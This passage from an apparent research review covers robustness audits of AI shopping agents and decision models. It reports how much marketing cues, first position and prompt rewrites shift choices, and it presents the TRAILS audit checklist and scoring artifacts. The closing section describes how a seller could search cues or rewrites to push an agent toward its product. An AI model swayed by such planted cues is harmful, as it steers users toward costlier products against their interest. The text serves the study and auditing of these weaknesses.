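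The 22% figure is approximate. A smaller repeat with the same prompt gave 17.2%, and three other ways of asking for a recommendation gave between 14.0% and 19.3%. GPT-4o's choices also depended far less on price when these sentences were present, with an estimated λ of about 0.1, compared with 1.1 for identical products without a cue. This weaker price sensitivity partly explains why the cue had such a high price equivalent even though it won only 72% of trials at equal prices.

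### The price of first position

Buecheler and colleagues used the same method to measure the effect of first position as a price difference. They showed the agent two identical products without a cue and raised the price of the first until the agent chose it half the time. The table shows this increase alongside those for two cues on headphones, and how often each model chose the more expensive of two identical products.

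| Model | Chose the product that cost 10% more | First position | Expert recommendation | "Keep it" wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1.0% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 3.2% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 1.9% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | Over 80% | 1.9% | Over 110% |
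| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | Over 80% | Not measurable | Not measurable |

All seven models almost always chose the first of two identical products at the same price. For the four models at the top of the table, a price difference of 1% to 3% was enough to eliminate this preference, which suggests that they used position mostly to break ties. The position effect was much stronger when GPT-4o saw the products in a screenshot. It chose the first product every time at equal prices and in 78% of trials when the prices differed by 30%.

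The figures for Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, are large because it hardly reacts to price, not because it finds first position or favourable wording extremely attractive. It chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time even when that product cost 80% more. The price equivalent is δ/λ, so it grows as price sensitivity, λ, shrinks. A cue with δ = 2 is worth 2% to an agent with λ = 1 and 20% to an agent with λ = 0.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the product recommended by experts 75% of the time at equal prices but gave it up for a small saving, so its price equivalent was low even though the cue strongly affected its choices. Buecheler and colleagues therefore advise auditors to also run the test without cues, and not to rank models by price equivalent alone.

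Combining results can also mislead, so an audit should show the separate results too. "Only a few left in stock" was worth 6.1% to GPT-4o when the product came first and 0.9% when it came second. These average 3.5%, but averaging the choice rates before finding the halfway point gives 1.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best-seller claim was worth 1.8% when the choice rates were averaged first, while the median for the six individual pairs was 10%.

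### When confidence reveals a fragile decision

Testing every decision under every rewrite takes many model runs, so it would help to know in advance which decisions are likely to change. For decision models, the probability of the chosen answer is a good guide. Zhang and colleagues took the quarter of each model's decisions with the highest confidence and counted how many changed under at least one rewrite of the table.

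| Model | How confidence was measured | Row classification | Fact verification | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Probability | 0.9% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| Kev-27B | Probability | 3.1% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Clef | Probability | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Probability | 1.8% | 15.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Ten answers | 2.6% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Stated by the model | 23.4% | 29.2% | 9.2% |
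| GPT-6 Luna | Ten answers | 20.2% | 48.7% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ten answers | 26.8% | 27.5% | 45.9% |

"Ten answers" means that the researchers asked the language model ten more times and counted how often it repeated its original decision. This worked fairly well for Qwen3.8-27B and was much more useful than asking it to state its confidence. GPT-6 Luna's figures look worse partly because it often changes its answer even when the request is identical.

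Confidence predicts flips because a rewrite usually shifts the model's preference only a little. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. The logarithm of their ratio, ln(0.6/0.4), is about 0.4, whereas at 95% and 5% it is about 2.9. A rewrite that moves this number by 1 towards "no" reverses the first decision but not the second. Zhang and colleagues found that the decision models' flip rates closely matched what small shifts of this kind, nearly unrelated to the item, would produce. Confidence predicts flips less well when the shifts are large, as when GPT-6 Luna Decisions receives the permitted answers in reverse order.

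A confident decision can also be stable but wrong. Stable errors made up 17% to 23% of decisions in row classification and anomaly detection, and the decision models were almost as confident in them as in their stable correct decisions. An auditor can therefore use confidence to choose which decisions to retest, but not to find all the mistakes.

### A checklist for experiments with agents

Many claims about agents concern how a group behaves, such as whether it cooperates. Ye and colleagues propose a checklist for auditing these claims, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), which separates choices about presentation from choices about experimental design.

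The presentation side covers the format of a description, the order and grouping of instructions, the wording, how the agent sees its history, and the order of interactions. The design side has eight headings, including the model, the agents' goals and memory, the rules of interaction, and group size.

An accompanying audit card turns the checklist into a procedure. The researcher first states the claim and what would count as preserving it. The next step is to classify each choice as relevant or irrelevant to the claim. The researcher then records the planned changes, tolerances and untested choices before looking at any results, runs the tests, and gives one of four verdicts:

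- robust, if the claim holds under every tested change;
- scope-limited, if it holds only under some of the relevant conditions;
- implementation-sensitive, if an irrelevant choice substantially changes the conclusion;
- inconclusive, if the tests cover too little or are too imprecise.

Ye and colleagues applied the card to the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The verdict was implementation-sensitive, because changing the persona's format cut cooperation by 75 points. The verdict on their claim about echo chambers on a simulated social network was inconclusive, because they had set no threshold for what counts as an echo chamber.

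The verdict depends heavily on which choices the researcher calls relevant. Ye and colleagues classify the wording of the game as relevant, so its 19-point effect only limits the claim's scope. Someone who considered the wording irrelevant would call the same result a failure. Ye and colleagues set no tolerance for the effect of the history's format, so they leave open whether its 6 points matter.

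### What the card would show about a study of messages

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) shows why a list of untested choices is useful. In the study, pairs of agents played four ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In half of the 19,200 matches, the agents could send each other a short, non-binding message before each round. The models were all small and open-weight: Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Falcon 3 7B.

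Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and less steady in five.

Lorè and colleagues always labeled the moves A and B, put A first, and listed the four lines of payoffs in the same order. They disclose this in their supplement and call it an unresolved question. An audit card would list all three choices as untested beside the main result, and the claim couldn't count as robust to changes in presentation.

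The gap matters because, in all four games, A was also the better move for both players if they both chose it. Messages raised the share of A by 18 to 23 percentage points across the games, to between 82% and 90%. The agents may have become more cooperative, or the messages may have strengthened a habit of choosing A or the first option. An agent that picks A at random with 90% probability each round changes its move 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), about as often as the agents with messages did.

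Lorè and colleagues point out that a preference for one letter can't explain the constant switching when there are no messages, since an agent with that preference would keep choosing that letter. This is right, but it doesn't rule out a letter preference when there are messages. Running the games again with the labels swapped and, separately, with the order reversed would show whether there is one.

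### When the scoring method causes the change

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the software that scores the answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six question sets, with 12 prompt templates for each. It compared older scoring methods with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

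One of the older methods accepts only answers in a fixed form, so it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Another scores the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, rather than a written answer. With the second method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Rankings of the four open models also became much more consistent between templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

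This is a serious objection to studies that measure changes in accuracy with rigid scoring. But stable accuracy doesn't imply stable decisions. Human markers checked a sample of answers for Hua and colleagues and found that for only 73% of questions were the answers under all 12 templates either all right or all wrong. Even where they were all wrong, the answer may have changed from one template to another.

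Several designs in earlier sections largely avoid the objection. When a shopping agent puts a product in the cart, nobody has to interpret what it wrote. Software acts directly on a decision model's probabilities, so a change in them is a real change in the decision. Buecheler and colleagues asked for a single word, "Left" or "Right", and could read at least 99.9% of the answers from the models they kept.

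Other designs are more vulnerable to distortion from invalid answers. Ye and colleagues' software recorded an unreadable answer as a defection, and TRAILS doesn't cover scoring. Zhang and colleagues counted invalid answers as flips, which matters for Llama-3.3-70B because half of its answers to one yes-or-no version of the question were unusable. Lorè and colleagues handled the problem better by leaving out the 39 matches with errors, then repeating the analysis with them included. None of the 96 results changed classification.

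### Rewrites that nobody tested

The 1% bound from 300 decisions applies only to rewrites like the ones in the audit. An agent that ignores column order may still react to a change of currency. Zhang and colleagues used 21 types of rewrite, none of which renamed columns or converted units, and they say that their results reveal little about either change.

A model can make consistent decisions under the presentation changes that one audit tests but not under others. Reordering or renaming the permitted answers changed few of Jev's decisions in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But when Buecheler and colleagues gave Jev product descriptions as structured data instead of ordinary text, the price equivalent of the best-seller claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8% for headphones and from 1.6% to more than 26% for coffee machines.

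Passing is also weaker evidence of invariance once developers know the list of rewrites, because they can train the agent on them. A better audit keeps some kinds of rewrite secret, such as all changes of unit, and tests the finished agent on them. This gives some evidence of how the agent handles new rewrites, but only ones that resemble the secret set.

A low average failure rate also does little to protect an agent from someone who is looking for failures. Suppose 1% of equivalent rewrites would make an agent switch to a seller's product, and the seller tries 300 of them at random. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Buecheler and colleagues showed that a much smaller search can work, though they tested cues rather than equivalent rewrites. They tried nine cues on each of five pairs of headphones and kept the strongest for each pair. In a new test, GPT-4o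 tolerated a price premium 13.3 percentage points higher for the chosen cues than the average for all nine.
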